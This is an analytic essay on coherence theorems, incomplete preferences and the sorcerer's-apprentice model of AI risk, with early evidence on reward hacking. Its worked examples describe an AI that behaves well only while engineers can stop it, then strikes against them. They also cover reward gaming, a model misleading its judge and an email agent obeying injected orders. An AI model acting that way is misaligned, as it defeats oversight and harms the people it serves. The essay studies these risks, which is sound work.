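Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, agreed that the theorems do not imply goals. But she took Yudkowsky to mean that if we assume an agent is goal-directed, then expected-utility maximisation is the right way to model it, and she thought Shah had refuted a different claim. She conceded that Yudkowsky's claim is of little use without further restrictions on the utility function, and concluded that researchers should look for better assumptions. Shah replied that readers were drawing the stronger conclusion, whatever Yudkowsky had intended.

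Shah and Kosoy also disagreed about whether an AI could plan well without having goals of its own. Shah gave the example of Google Maps, which finds good routes for people without trying to acquire resources. Kosoy replied that Google Maps searches a map that somebody gave it, while a generally intelligent planner would build its own model of the world. Any good model, she argued, would imply that resources are useful. She also doubted that having a person carry out the plans would help. A person who didn't understand a plan would only be acting as an extension of the AI, and if they did understand it, they could just as well let the AI carry it out.

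Kosoy is probably right that a general planner would know how useful resources are. Whether it would include them in its plans depends on how it chooses between plans, which the coherence theorems don't determine.

### Pressure towards consistency

Grace thinks that Shah's objection proves less than people take it to prove. It shows that no behaviour is logically impossible for a coherent agent, but for predicting AI we need to know which behaviours are likely. She also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can invent a utility function to fit it. Coherence depends on what the agent in fact prefers. (Meacham and Weisberg's cash machine, which one can represent as a hard-working human teller, makes a similar point.)

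In her example, an assistant program buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week, upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then accepts a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 a week for less than the original $5 would have bought. If the program values talking to gym salespeople, it did well. But if it wants a good membership and more money for its owner, and weighs these differently in each comparison, both the program and its users have a reason to change how it chooses.

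Grace describes three ways such reasons could have an effect: the agent may revise its own preferences, its makers may correct or select against the inconsistency, or more consistent agents may win in competition. She expects the revised agent to resemble the original. If the number of blue balls a creature will trade for a red one varies between 10 and 15, revision might fix it at 12, but is much less likely to leave the creature wanting to perform one particular sequence of twitches. She also thinks greater coherence will usually make an agent more goal-directed, because an agent that stops working against itself gets more done.

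She cautions that nobody knows how strong the pressure is, and that people still make Allais's inconsistent choices after hundreds of thousands of years of evolution. The argument also applies directly only to systems that already have something like preferences.

A later commenter on Shah's post gave a reason to expect strong pressure in one important case. When developers use reinforcement learning to train a system on its results, a strategy that runs in circles scores lower, so training will tend to remove it, along with any unusual preference for circular histories that might have justified it. Another participant replied that this is a good argument for a premise Yudkowsky had tended to leave unstated, that outcomes are what matters to the agent. That seems right. Developers do train AI systems on outcomes, and this is a better reason to expect goal-directed AI than any theorem about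 preferences. But it depends on how people build AI, which they could change.

### The theorem that nobody had proved

Shah had accepted for the sake of argument that an agent must look like an expected-utility maximiser to avoid dominated strategies. In 2023 Elliott Thornley denied this too. AI safety writers had long appealed to "coherence theorems" as proof, but Thornley examined the theorems they cited and found that none proved it.

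The theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are not about dominated strategies, so they cannot show what happens to an agent that violates the axioms. Dutch book arguments show that an agent can be led into a sure loss, but only if its beliefs are inconsistent. Suppose someone gives a probability of 0.6 to rain and 0.6 to no rain. They will pay 60 cents for each of two tickets, one that pays $1 if it rains and one that pays $1 if it doesn't, so they spend $1.20 and are certain to get back $1. This is a reason why an agent's probabilities should add up to 1, but it does not restrict the agent's preferences.

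The complete class theorem comes closest to showing that advanced agents must act as if they maximise expected utility. The theorem is roughly that an agent's policy maximises expected utility for some set of probabilities if no other policy does better in some circumstances and worse in none. But it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive. Omohundro overlooks completeness in his 2007 derivation, which seems to be where the coherence argument began. Gustafsson argues for completeness, but his money-pump arguments for the other three axioms assume it. So if an agent can have incomplete preferences without being exploited, most of the case for the other axioms is also in doubt.

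### Swapping without losing

An agent with incomplete preferences has a preferential gap between some options, so a small improvement to one of them need not make the agent prefer it. Suppose A is a contract to carry grain for $1,000, A+ is the same contract for $1,050, and B is a contract to carry medicine. A routing program with incomplete preferences might rank A+ above A but not rank B against either.

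The program starts with A+. A broker offers to swap A+ for B, and the program may accept, since it does not prefer A+ to B. The broker then offers to swap B for A, and the program may accept that too. It now has the grain contract but is $50 worse off than when it started, although it could have kept A+. This is the standard money pump against incomplete preferences.

But the program's preferences don't force it to accept both swaps. Thornley suggests that an agent should never take an option it ranks below one it has already passed up. Under this rule, the program will refuse A because it has given up A+, and will keep the medicine contract. It doesn't rank the medicine contract below either grain contract, so it is no worse off by its own ranking.

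The rule will not force an agent to act against its preferences if those preferences are transitive and the agent knows which trades it will be offered and can predict its own later choices. Suppose an agent has passed up X and must now choose between Y, which it ranks below X, and Z, which it ranks below Y. The rule forbids Y, so the agent would have to take Z, the option it likes least. But if its preferences are transitive, it also ranks Z below X. Both remaining options are then worse than X, and an agent that foresaw this would have taken X. An agent that meets unexpected offers can still end up worse off, but Thornley would blame its lack of information rather than its preferences.

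Shah shared these doubts about completeness but objected to the claim that there are no coherence theorems. He pointed out that every theorem has assumptions, and he offered a small theorem of his own. If an agent puts a price on every possible swap, and no series of swaps can leave it where it started but with less money, then its preferences contain no cycles. Thornley replied that having no cycles is a much weaker condition than maximising expected utility. An agent with a price for every swap also has no preferential gaps, so the example assumes completeness too. By the end they agreed on the mathematics and disagreed mainly about whether earlier writers had made a serious mistake.

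### Will a capable agent fill its own gaps?

The alignment researcher John Wentworth once used incomplete preferences as a counterexample to the coherence argument. He imagined an agent that won't trade anchovy pizza for mushroom, or mushroom for anchovy. Four years later, in *Why Not Subagents?* (2023), he and David Lorell withdrew the example and argued that incomplete preferences do lead to dominated strategies, and that capable agents will tend to make commitments that complete their preferences.

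One can think of such an agent as a committee whose members have different utility functions. It ranks one option above another only if all the members agree, and any member can veto a swap. Suppose it holds contract A and will be offered B for A, then A+ for B. One member ranks B below A, and the other ranks B above A+. The first member vetoes the first swap, so the agent keeps A. Making both swaps would have given it A+, which both members prefer to A, so the agent has passed up a sure gain, though nobody has taken any money from it.

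The members could prevent this by making an agreement in advance. Suppose the two members are Alice and Bob, and chance will decide, with equal probability, which of two swaps the agent is offered. One swap would raise Alice's utility by 3 and lower Bob's by 1, and the other would do the reverse. If Alice and Bob keep their vetoes, the agent refuses either swap. If they agree in advance to accept whichever comes up, each gains 0.5 × 3 − 0.5 × 1 = 1 on average. The agent then acts as if it maximised the sum of their utilities, and an agent that maximises that sum has no gaps in its preferences.

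In a comment on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the argument covers only agents that follow a "myopic veto rule", judging each swap without thinking about the next. Sami Petersen developed this reply into a set of theorems in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* (2023). His agent compares whole plans at the start and follows one that it ranks below no other. In the case of the contracts, it would swap A for B and then either keep B or go on to A+. It would not keep A, because it could reach A+ by making both swaps. Petersen proved that such an agent avoids dominated strategies while its preferences remain incomplete, however large or complicated its set of possible choices.

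But an agent that compares whole plans would also accept whichever of the two random swaps came up, as Alice and Bob agreed to do. A critic commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objected that the proposal merely moves the whole process to the first moment, when the agent picks a plan, and that the agent then behaves as though it had complete preferences favouring that plan. Petersen answered that even an agent facing a single choice can meaningfully have incomplete preferences. If the routing program picks medicine over grain once, this does not show that it ranks medicine higher, since it might equally well have picked grain, and an extra $50 would not have decided the choice.

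Petersen has the stronger argument in this exchange, because Shah's construction shows that any single course of behaviour fits some complete set of preferences. Every agent therefore behaves as though its preferences were complete. To distinguish agents with complete preferences from those with incomplete ones, we have to ask what they would have done if the options had been slightly different. Thornley's proposal for the shutdown problem depends on this difference.

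Another commenter argued that for any capable agent with incomplete preferences, one could construct a similarly powerful agent with complete preferences, and that the second agent would often be simpler. This may well be true, and it could matter if training favours simple agents. It is a reason to think that developers could end up with a maximiser by default, but it does not prove that they must.

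### What exploitation costs and what avoiding it costs

The philosopher Adam Bales published a broader assessment of the argument in 2023. He answered no to three questions: whether money pumps support every axiom, whether advanced AI would avoid being pumped, and whether we would learn anything useful if it did.

Bales argues that continuity is the axiom without a proper money pump. Suppose an AI violates it by treating some disaster as infinitely bad. It will pay a penny to avoid any risk of the disaster, whether 10% or one in a trillion. That may be excessive, but it is not a guaranteed loss, because the penny buys a reduction in risk. Bales suspects that the money pump for completeness succeeds when the aim is only to model how an AI behaves, so he and Thornley reject the same premise for different reasons.

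His objection to the idea that advanced AI will avoid exploitation draws on institutions that survive harsh competition. Many company boards decide by majority vote, although this can produce circular preferences. If Alice ranks three plans X, Y, Z, Bob ranks them Z, X, Y, and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X, then the board prefers X to Y, Y to Z, and Z to X, by two votes to one each time. Companies still use majority voting, presumably because the flaw seldom does them much harm or because voting has benefits that make up for it.

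An inconsistency in an agent's preferences does harm only if somebody knows about it, wants to exploit it and controls the right goods, or if events happen to produce the sequence of choices an exploiter would offer. Such a person may also have easier ways to take an AI's money, such as lying to it or knowing more about the stock market. Developers might therefore do better to teach the AI finance than to make its preferences fit the axioms. Exact expected-utility calculations also become intractable when an agent distinguishes many possible states of the world.

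An AI that designs its own successor has a further reason to keep cyclic preferences. Suppose it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. A consistent successor must lack one of these preferences, so it might prefer A to C. It would then pay to exchange C for A, and the original AI would see this as paying for a worse outcome. On Omohundro's account of goal preservation, an agent judges a change by the preferences it already has, which counts against his expectation that self-improving systems would remove their own inconsistencies.

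These are considerations rather than measurements. Bales accepts that much work will go into making AI systems competent, and he thinks it is reasonable to make the weaker claim that this work will push them towards approximate expected-utility maximisation, mostly in situations they meet often or where people are likely to exploit them.

### Preferences about actions

Bales agreed with Shah that the conclusion is uninformative unless we can restrict which utility functions an AI may have. Many discussions implicitly restrict them by assuming that utility depends only on the state of the world. An agent that cares only about results has no objection in principle to lying, stealing or disabling its off switch, but an agent can also care about how it gets results.

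Suppose a share-trading program gets a utility of 1 at each step for doing what a pure profit maximiser would do, provided that this is legal. If the profit maximiser would break the law, the program gets 1 for making no trade. Anything else gets 0. This program maximises expected utility just as strictly as the profit maximiser does. Giving up illegal profits isn't a dominated strategy for it, because its utility function doesn't rank those profits above staying within the law.

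Writing down such a utility function is easier than training a system to have it. A developer can check profits every day, but a court may take years to decide whether a trade was legal. One option is to train a profit maximiser first, then train another system to copy it except where it breaks the law. This might roughly double the cost, and it would not help if the profit maximiser is too dangerous to train. An experimental method called MONA instead rewards an agent only for the current step and for an overseer's approval of what it is doing. The agent then has less reason to spend several steps setting up a way to cheat. Both approaches depend on judging actions correctly, which becomes harder as the agent becomes more capable than its judges.

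### Which versions of the argument survive

The coherence argument does not show that every advanced AI must act as if it maximises expected utility, but a conditional version of it is sound. If an agent has complete preferences over final outcomes and satisfies the other axioms, then it does act this way, and the arguments about protecting goals and acquiring resources apply to it. Anyone who uses this version has to explain why a particular system would have such preferences.

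Grace's version, in which waste creates pressure for consistency, also survives, and Bales's weaker claim is close to it. It suggests that an agent will be coherent in some of its choices but not others. A trading program that keeps selling shares and buying them back at a higher price will lose money every day until its owner fixes it. The same program might have circular preferences about which charity should receive its profits, but if it never makes such a choice, nobody has a reason to discover them. Researchers can measure how consistent trained systems are and whether they become more consistent as they improve, and some have begun to do this with language models.

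The most worrying version of the argument hardly depends on the theorems. Companies want AI systems that achieve results over long periods, and they train them by rewarding results, so some of these systems may come to care about results and little else. Knowing what a system's goals are and how far into the future they extend is more useful for assessing that risk than knowing whether its preferences satisfy the independence axiom.

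## The criticism that the model yields a sorcerer's-apprentice view of danger

The coherence theorems do not tell us what an advanced AI will want, so researchers who reason about an idealised agent have to supply a goal themselves. When MIRI's researchers explained their work to wider audiences, they chose the goal from the sorcerer's apprentice. Critics think this example shows what is wrong with the whole approach. They make four claims about how the idealised agent leads people to picture danger:

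- Harm comes from an AI that obeys an instruction to the letter.
- The AI has a single goal, fixed from the moment somebody switches it on.
- It fails suddenly, and nobody can then stop it.
- People who worry about such an AI neglect misuse, institutions and the ways in which many systems interact.

Any of these may be true of the stories people tell about the idealised agent without being true of the agent itself.

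### A broom that maximises expected utility

In May 2016 Yudkowsky gave a talk at Stanford, and MIRI's *AI Alignment* is an abridged transcript of it. He used the version of the tale in Disney's film *Fantasia*, in which Mickey Mouse enchants a broom to fill a cauldron. Yudkowsky gave the broom this utility function:

U = 1 if the cauldron is full, 0 if it is empty

The goal looks modest because the broom gains no utility from adding water once the cauldron is full. Soares (2017), in *Ensuring Smarter-than-human Intelligence Has a Positive Outcome*, a similar talk at Google, explained that the trouble comes from maximising expected utility. Suppose the broom assigns a probability of 0.99 to the cauldron being full, because there might be a leak or "full" might mean slightly above the brim. If another bucket raises that probability to 0.999, the broom's expected utility rises by 0.009. Fetching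 the bucket doesn't reduce its utility, because its utility function covers only the cauldron. So the broom keeps fetching buckets, for the same reason that Bostrom's agent keeps recounting its paperclips.

Mickey cares about much more than the cauldron. In Yudkowsky's version, he loses 10 points if the workshop floods, gains 0.2 if the result is funny and loses 1,000 if somebody dies, among other things. Suppose the extra bucket has a 1% chance of causing a flood. By Mickey's standards, the expected loss is 0.01 × 10 = 0.1, far more than the gain of 0.009, so he would stop. He and the broom disagree because the broom is capable enough to have options beyond leaving the cauldron empty or filling it once. If those were its only options, the two would agree on which was better, and leaving floods out of the broom's utility function would do no harm.

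Soares quotes Stuart Russell's general statement of the problem. When a system optimises a function of many variables but its objective depends on only some of them, it will often push the others to extreme values. If the cargo-routing program's utility function includes arrival times but not fuel, it will run the ship at full speed to save a few minutes, even though going 10% faster burns about a third more fuel per hour.

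Yudkowsky showed that the obvious repair, subtracting a penalty for the broom's impact on everything else, is difficult because impact is hard to define. If the penalty counts how many things an action disturbs, an AI that knows about gravity will conclude that moving a bucket disturbs, at least slightly, everything within reach of light, so every action gets the same penalty. If the penalty instead measures how far the world ends up from where it would have been had the AI done nothing, an AI that cures cancer would have a reason to make sure the patients die anyway, so that the death statistics stay the same.

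Yudkowsky admitted that arguing from a film is a fallacy, but thought the broom's behaviour was plausible given its utility function. The arithmetic supports this view, since a system that maximises that function, with no penalty for effort, will keep pouring. Critics ask why anybody should expect an advanced AI to be such a system.

### Does the danger come from obedience?

Critics took the picture of a machine that follows orders too literally from earlier writing about the dangers of AI. Loosemore (2014), in *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, quotes a 2012 article in which the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus imagined an all-powerful computer, programmed to maximise human pleasure, that puts everyone on a dopamine drip. Marcus thought almost any easy solution would lead back to the sorcerer's apprentice, a genie that has "given us what we've asked for, rather than what we truly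 desire". Loosemore also quotes two writers associated with MIRI who compared a superintelligence to a "Golem Genie", which has enormous power and recognises only precise specifications of rules and values.

Loosemore considered such scenarios incoherent because they require an AI that is too clever for anyone to stop, yet thinks benevolence might include doing something to people violently against their will. Hibbard had objected on similar grounds in 2006 to Yudkowsky's scenario of a galaxy of tiny smiling faces, arguing that an AI able to control the galaxy could tell a smiley from a human face.

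Loosemore blamed an assumption he called the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility, under which the AI never questions a conclusion it has reached. A real AI would know that its concepts were vague, that its probabilities could be wrong and that it had cut its searches short. If its engineers told it that the plan for a dopamine drip resulted from a design error, it would have good reason to believe them. Loosemore predicted that it would notice the contradiction and make itself safe.

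The psychologist Steven Pinker made a related objection in 2018. ArtsJournal's *Afraid The Robots Will Take Over?* quotes him calling a system that pursued one goal while oblivious to every other "artificially stupid". He thought no technologically sophisticated society would build such a system and give it power. *Elon Musk Blasts Harvard's Steven Pinker Over Comments Dismissing the Threat* (Morris, 2018) reports Musk's reply on Twitter that Pinker was confusing the narrow AI in a car with general AI, which Musk said would have an "open-ended utility function". Musk's reply assumed the point in dispute, which was whether general AI would have such a function.

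A better answer is that an AI can understand an instruction without being motivated to follow it. *Is the Doctrine of Logical Infallibility Taken Seriously?*, a forum reply to Loosemore, grants that the AI would listen to the engineers' protests, understand them and realise that the engineers now regarded its goal as a mistake. It would carry on because nobody had built it to want what the engineers want.

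Suppose the AI's utility is the total amount of pleasure, which is 100 if it installs the drips and 60 if it helps people in ordinary ways. The AI is 99% sure, correctly, that its engineers would object to the drips. But their wishes are not part of its utility function, so installing the drips still has an expected utility of 100.

Soares points out that a more intelligent AI should have fewer false beliefs, but not necessarily a better goal. A false belief about the world tends to lower the AI's score on its own objective, so the AI has a reason to find and correct the error. It has no such reason to correct a wrong goal, because it can score highly by that goal.

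The engineers' objections do matter to the AI if the engineers can act on them. Let s be the probability that they would stop the attempt and leave the AI with nothing. The drips are then worth 100 × (1 − s), which is less than 60 if s is above 0.4. An AI that its engineers can easily stop will therefore help people in ordinary ways and do well in every test. This is how an AI could work as intended during development but fail after it became smarter than its programmers, which Yudkowsky predicted and Loosemore found absurd.

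Loosemore's point about design is harder to dismiss. The broom stores its goal separately from its knowledge, so nothing it learns can alter the goal. In the kind of system he preferred, many simple elements adjust to one another until they roughly satisfy a large number of weak constraints, and the same process produces both goals and beliefs. He observed that nobody had built a human-level AI of the logical kind, whereas the world's roughly seven billion people were all examples of the other kind.

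People show that a mind's goals can respond to context, but not that the goals will be the ones its maker wanted. Soares uses the human case as evidence that the goals will differ from what the maker wanted. Natural selection favoured only genetic fitness, yet people value love, justice and good food for their own sake, and they use contraception. Learning what natural selection favoured does not make people want more children.

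Timing is also a problem. A superintelligence could work out what its developers meant by "do what we mean", but they have to create its goal, or the process that forms its goal, before it can do that. They can correct the goal later only if the AI is already corrigible.

*The Hidden Complexity of Wishes* removes obedience from the story. It describes an Outcome Pump, an imaginary device that resets time until it produces a future that scores well on a function set by its user. The device has no mind, so it can't misunderstand a request or follow one too literally. Its user wants to get his mother out of a burning building. As a precaution, the function gives a huge negative score to any future in which he presses a Regret Button. A burning beam kills him as he reaches for the button, and that future scores well because he never pressed it.

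So literal obedience comes from popular accounts of the model. An idealised agent need not have received an order, and it is dangerous if its utility function differs from ours in a way that matters. Theorists encouraged the misunderstanding by using brooms and genies as illustrations, and journalists repeated it. Wolchover (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem*, introduced Russell's research with a genie that receives the wish "make my home eco-friendly". But Russell was objecting to fixed objectives, however well worded. He proposes machines that learn what people want and remain uncertain about it, as the robot does in *The Off-Switch Game*, which he co-wrote.

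### Agents that take instructions in English

Language models made the critics' case much stronger, because people could now give an AI a goal in ordinary words. In *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini discuss language agents, which are programs that repeatedly call a language model to plan and act, and that store their goals, beliefs and plans as sentences. In a 2023 experiment, researchers put 'generative agents' of this kind in a simulated town. One agent, Sam Moore, had the goal of running in a local election and spent the day asking the other residents for their votes.

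Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents bypass the problem of specifying a reward. In a 2017 experiment, researchers tried to train an agent to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one by rewarding it for the height of the red brick's underside. The agent flipped the brick upside down instead. A language agent given the instruction "Put the red Legos on top of the blue Legos" would recognise flipping the brick as a bad plan. Its user could also tell it not to harm anyone, and could read its plans before it carried them out.

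To estimate how much this matters, Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini started from four probabilities that the philosopher Joe Carlsmith published in 2021. Each is conditional on somebody building artificial general intelligence (AGI) and on the earlier steps in the table having happened. They then made two revisions to these probabilities, one large and one modest.

| Step | Carlsmith | Large revision | Modest revision |
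|---|---|---|---|
| Safe AGI is much harder to build than unsafe AGI | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| Some AGI meets inputs that make it seek power | 0.65 | 0.325 | 0.49 |
| Humanity permanently loses power as a result | 0.4 | 0.04 | 0.2 |
| This is an existential catastrophe | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| All four | about 10% | about 0.05% | about 1.9% |

The two revised totals rest on the same argument but differ by a factor of almost 40. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini believe that language agents reduce two of the probabilities "very substantially", and the total depends on whether this means dividing by ten or by two. The table helps show what their argument would imply, but it adds no evidence that the argument is right.

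*Frontier AI Ethics* (Lazar, 2024) describes the ability that the argument relies on. Lazar asked GPT-4 to imagine being an assistance robot that sees a woman leaving a supermarket with several bags and reaching for a small child's hand. According to GPT-4's response, she might struggle to hold on to both, and the robot should carry the shopping rather than offer to hold the child's hand, which could make the child or the mother uncomfortable. If she declined help, the robot should respect her wishes.

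Lazar notes that people have worried about AI that does harm while optimising for its objective in an "obtusely literal sense". A user can now tell a language agent to pursue an objective only at reasonable cost and to check back if unsure. In 2017, Soares used almost the same instruction, to fill a cauldron without working too hard or causing unexpected harm, as an example of a goal that is easy to understand but that nobody could write as code. Nobody has done so since, but training on human text has produced systems that can apply the instruction to everyday cases.

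Some critics conclude that human values are easier to specify than the theorists thought. If an AI model can judge plans about as well as a thoughtful person, it can serve as a usable specification. Defenders reply that they always expected a superintelligence to understand human values, and that the hard part was to make it care about them. This reply describes the sorcerer's-apprentice argument accurately, but it understates what has changed. The theorists worried that an AI would understand people only after it had become too powerful to correct. Developers can still retrain today's systems, which already understand people fairly well, and can use one system's judgement to train another. However, a plan can score well with such a judge either because it is good or because it misleads the judge, and a more capable system will be better at misleading.

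Lazar himself separates understanding from motivation. He holds that moral behaviour in people requires moral concepts, a sensible way of organising them, the motivation to act accordingly and enough self-control to do so. He thinks that only the concepts are no longer a definitive hurdle for AI. He also warns that current training methods work best when raters judge the same behaviour that developers want to shape. Raters who judge text can directly improve a model's text, but there is less reason to expect the same success with an agent's actions.

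An English instruction is therefore part of the model's input rather than its utility function, and its effect depends on the habits that training has produced. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini themselves give the example of InstructGPT, which OpenAI trained to give helpful answers to harmless questions. When somebody asked it how to steal without getting caught, it explained how. It seems to have learned to be helpful whether or not the help was harmful.

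They also consider whether the language model inside an agent might develop its own goals and slip them into the agent's plans, such as a plan for a Valentine's Day party. They think this unlikely because nobody tells the model that its answers control an agent, and because it could keep a long-term plan only in a memory that people can read. This reasonably described the agents of 2023, which people built from chat models. Developers have since trained language models specifically to work as agents, and these models have plenty of evidence about what their outputs do.

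Language agents can also be too obedient without being too literal. Lazar explains that they do not clearly distinguish their user's commands from the data they read. If an assistant that sorts email opens a message containing an order to forward all private mail to a stranger, it may understand the order correctly and carry it out, even though the order did not come from its user.

### One goal, fixed from the start

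The model allows any goal, however complicated, so Mickey's long list of likes and dislikes would be a valid utility function. Pinker's complaint about a system that is oblivious to every goal but one therefore applies to the paperclip story rather than the model.

The model, however, assumes that an agent's utility function never changes. Even a value learner of the kind Dewey proposed follows a fixed rule for learning what to value. Critics who say that real systems do not work like this are criticising the model itself.

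In 2019 Eric Drexler of the Future of Humanity Institute argued that developers could achieve superhuman ability across a wide range of tasks by combining many AI services, each with a limited job and no need for long-term goals about the world. Soares had already warned that, in designs of this kind, one part of the system might itself be an open-ended optimiser, for example of the system's memory use, without the designers noticing. Still, Drexler showed that predicting highly capable AI does not require predicting a single powerful agent. Whether developers build such an agent anyway depends on how much more useful it would be than a collection of services.

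After language models arrived, critics could point to real systems. Tan Zhi-Xuan and three co-authors argued in 2024 that preferences do not capture what people value, and that AI systems should instead follow standards suited to their social roles, such as assistant. In a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, objected to the assumption that an AI must single-mindedly pursue one narrow goal. He thought models picked up a wide range of human-like motives from their training text, though he still took the risk of dangerous behaviour seriously.

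*Today's AIs Aren't Paperclip Maximizers. That Doesn't Mean They're Not Risky* (2025), which Salib co-wrote for AI Frontiers, develops the point about imitation. The older arguments treated an AI's goal as a random draw from all possible goals, but a system that becomes intelligent by imitating people should end up with goals roughly like theirs. The older arguments also suggest that better reasoning goes with more maximising, yet language models became excellent reasoners without becoming maximisers of any kind. Salib and his co-author find it hard to imagine a language model endlessly re-counting the paperclips it has fetched for its user.

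Defenders have two replies. The first is that training may instil goals that nobody stated, which is called goal misgeneralisation. Soares predicted in 2017 that this would happen to systems trained as black boxes. In an experiment that Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini recount, researchers trained an agent to open chests with keys in mazes with many chests and few keys. When they moved it to mazes with many keys and few chests, it pursued keys as a goal in themselves, not just as a means of opening chests. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini find this disturbing because power is a useful means to almost any end, so training might produce a system that pursues power for its own sake.

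No one gave this agent a literal instruction to collect keys, and it did not start with that goal. The critics are therefore right that the broom is a poor guide to how a trained system gets its goals. But the experiment is not reassuring about what those goals will be, and goals learned this way are harder to predict than goals somebody has written down.

The other reply, which AI Frontiers concedes, is that training on results brings back the pressure to maximise. Developers build a reasoning model by further training an ordinary language model, rewarding long chains of reasoning that reach correct answers to problems a computer can check. This resembles the training of AlphaZero, which mastered board games with strategies that people often found alien. The extra training could pull a model away from the human-like behaviour it learned by imitation.

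A small example shows how such a pull could work. Suppose that 90% of the time a model hands in its work as soon as it seems finished, as most people in its training text would, and the other 10% of the time it keeps checking. Work handed in at once passes an automatic test 90% of the time, and work the model keeps checking passes 95% of the time. If each round of training strengthens each habit in proportion to its success, the odds of checking grow by a factor of 0.95/0.90 every round. After 100 rounds, the model keeps checking about 96% of the time, though nobody told it to.

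Now suppose that developers deduct 0.06 from the reward for the time spent checking. The careful habit earns 0.89 on average and the quick one 0.90, so the careful habit gradually disappears. The model goes to extremes like the broom only when extra effort earns more reward than developers deduct for it. Reinforcement learning does not have to produce a relentless maximiser, but developers have to deduct for every drawback they care about, and the drawbacks of a project lasting weeks are much harder to list than those of a short test.

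Some defenders add that their argument was always about AI that can pursue long-term projects in the world better than people can, so the mild behaviour of a chatbot is no evidence against it. This is logically correct, but if they discount every well-behaved system as not yet capable enough, nobody can test their theory before it is too late unless they say in advance which abilities they expect to make AI dangerous.

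### Sudden and unstoppable failure

The utility function does not determine how fast an AI will improve or how many people will be able to stop it. Soares treated large, rapid gains in capability as a separate premise. They could occur, for example, if a company bought a small AI firm and gave it huge numbers of processors, or if a system found improvements to its own design. He compared advanced AI to a space probe, which engineers can repair after launch only if its antenna, its receiver and the code that installs repairs all still work.

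Maximisation does make one kind of sudden change more likely, though. In the dopamine drip example, the AI helps people in ordinary ways as long as the engineers' chance of stopping it is above 0.4. Suppose this chance falls slowly over several years as the AI's abilities grow. A perfect maximiser never turns against the engineers when the chance is 0.41 and always does when it is 0.39, so they see no change in its behaviour beforehand.

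Real systems make mistakes, and this changes the forecast. Suppose the AI is erratic like the person in the off-switch game, and makes an attempt with probability 1/(1 + exp(−D/10)), where D is the expected gain from trying. When the engineers' chance of stopping it is 0.6, D is 100 × 0.4 − 60 = −20, so the AI makes an attempt about 12% of the time. In 1,000 such situations, the AI would make about 119 attempts and the engineers would stop about 71, so they would have plenty of warning before the AI became hard to stop.

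This criticism therefore applies to the model itself, because the absence of any warning results from assuming that the agent chooses perfectly. Even with warning, people might not be safe. The same calculation implies that about 48 attempts succeed during the period of warning, and with large enough stakes even one could be too many. Developers might also respond by training the AI until they see no more attempts, which could make it better behaved or merely better at judging when it will get away with something.

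Pinker's confidence that no sophisticated society would give power to such a system is open to a similar doubt. His prediction is reasonable for an AI that behaves stupidly in tests, but the argument about the drips concerns one that behaves well in tests because its engineers can still stop it. People do give power to systems that perform well in tests.

### Misuse, institutions and more than one agent

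In his 2017 talk, Soares said that the wrong people building superintelligence first should not be the focus until there was reason to think that the right people could get good results from it. If nobody can align an AI with any goal, developers with good and bad intentions will produce equally bad outcomes.

His own example suggests otherwise. He imagined a box that, given any mathematical function, finds an input that makes the output extremely large. He said he knew how to use it to cause a random catastrophe, but not how to do good with it. Someone who wants a catastrophe does not need to control which one the box causes. Systems well short of superintelligence also follow instructions well enough to help criminals do a great deal of harm. People can therefore misuse AI before anyone solves alignment, and the idealised agent gives no reason to treat misuse as a lesser danger.

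Lazar thinks public debate split into two camps, one concerned with familiar harms such as exploitative labour and the other with human extinction, and that both overlooked the dangers in between. He describes an AI companion that somebody has confided in since their teens. A billionaire buys the company that runs it and orders all its companions to nudge their users towards his political views. The AI does exactly what its owner intends, so checking whether it shares its owner's goals would reveal no problem. The idealised-agent model takes the utility function as given and does not cover who should choose it.

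The omission is real, but it is harder to show that the model draws attention away from such cases. Lazar gives an impression of a debate and does not measure where researchers spend their time. Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini reject most of the sorcerer's-apprentice view, yet they also set misuse aside at the start of their paper, so the choice to study accidents does not depend on accepting that view.

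Expected utility applies equally well to several agents, so the neglect of interaction comes from studying one agent at a time. AI Frontiers argues that even an AI with fairly human goals could be dangerous, because people themselves fight over scarce resources. How an AI treats people may depend on how it expects them to treat it.

Suppose cooperating with people is worth 10 to an AI if they cooperate too and nothing if they try to destroy it, while striking first is worth 6 either way. If q is the probability that people will try to destroy it, the expected value of cooperation is 10 × (1 − q), and the AI strikes first when q is above 0.4. It can do so without misunderstanding anything or having a strange goal. People may reason about the AI in the same way, so each side's fear can make the other's more reasonable.

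Salib and his co-author propose changing the payoffs through law, by letting sufficiently capable AI systems make contracts, own property and bring certain lawsuits. If these rights raised the value of mutual cooperation to 15, the AI would strike first only when q was above 0.6. But property would also give the AI resources it could use in a conflict. If the same rights raised the value of striking first from 6 to 9, the threshold would fall back to 0.4. Whether legal rights would make people safer therefore depends on how much an AI could gain from trade and how much of its new wealth it could turn into power.

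## Tests of the model on trained systems, 2016 to 2026

Researchers can now test the idealised agent against capable AI systems by comparing what such an agent would do in a system's place with what the system did. The idealised agent has predicted failures best where a system had a score to raise. It has been a poorer guide to language models' preferences, how consistently they act and how they behave in large numbers.

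### The boat that never finished

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei, describes an agent trained by reinforcement learning to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, but not directly for getting round the course. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean a good race. Instead, the agent circled in a lagoon, knocking over the same three targets each time they reappeared. Its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, but on average the agent scored 20% more than human players.

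An idealised agent that maximised the score would also have stayed in the lagoon if that was where the most points were. DeepMind (2020) treats the points as a shaping reward, which is given on the way to completing a task to make learning easier. Such a reward can change which policy is best unless it is "potential-based". Without discounting, a potential-based reward gives each position s a value v(s), such as how far along the course the boat is as a percentage, and rewards each move from s to s′ with v(s′) − v(s). Moving from 40% to 50% earns 10 points and going back loses them, so a full circle earns nothing, whereas every circle in CoastRunners earned the same points again.

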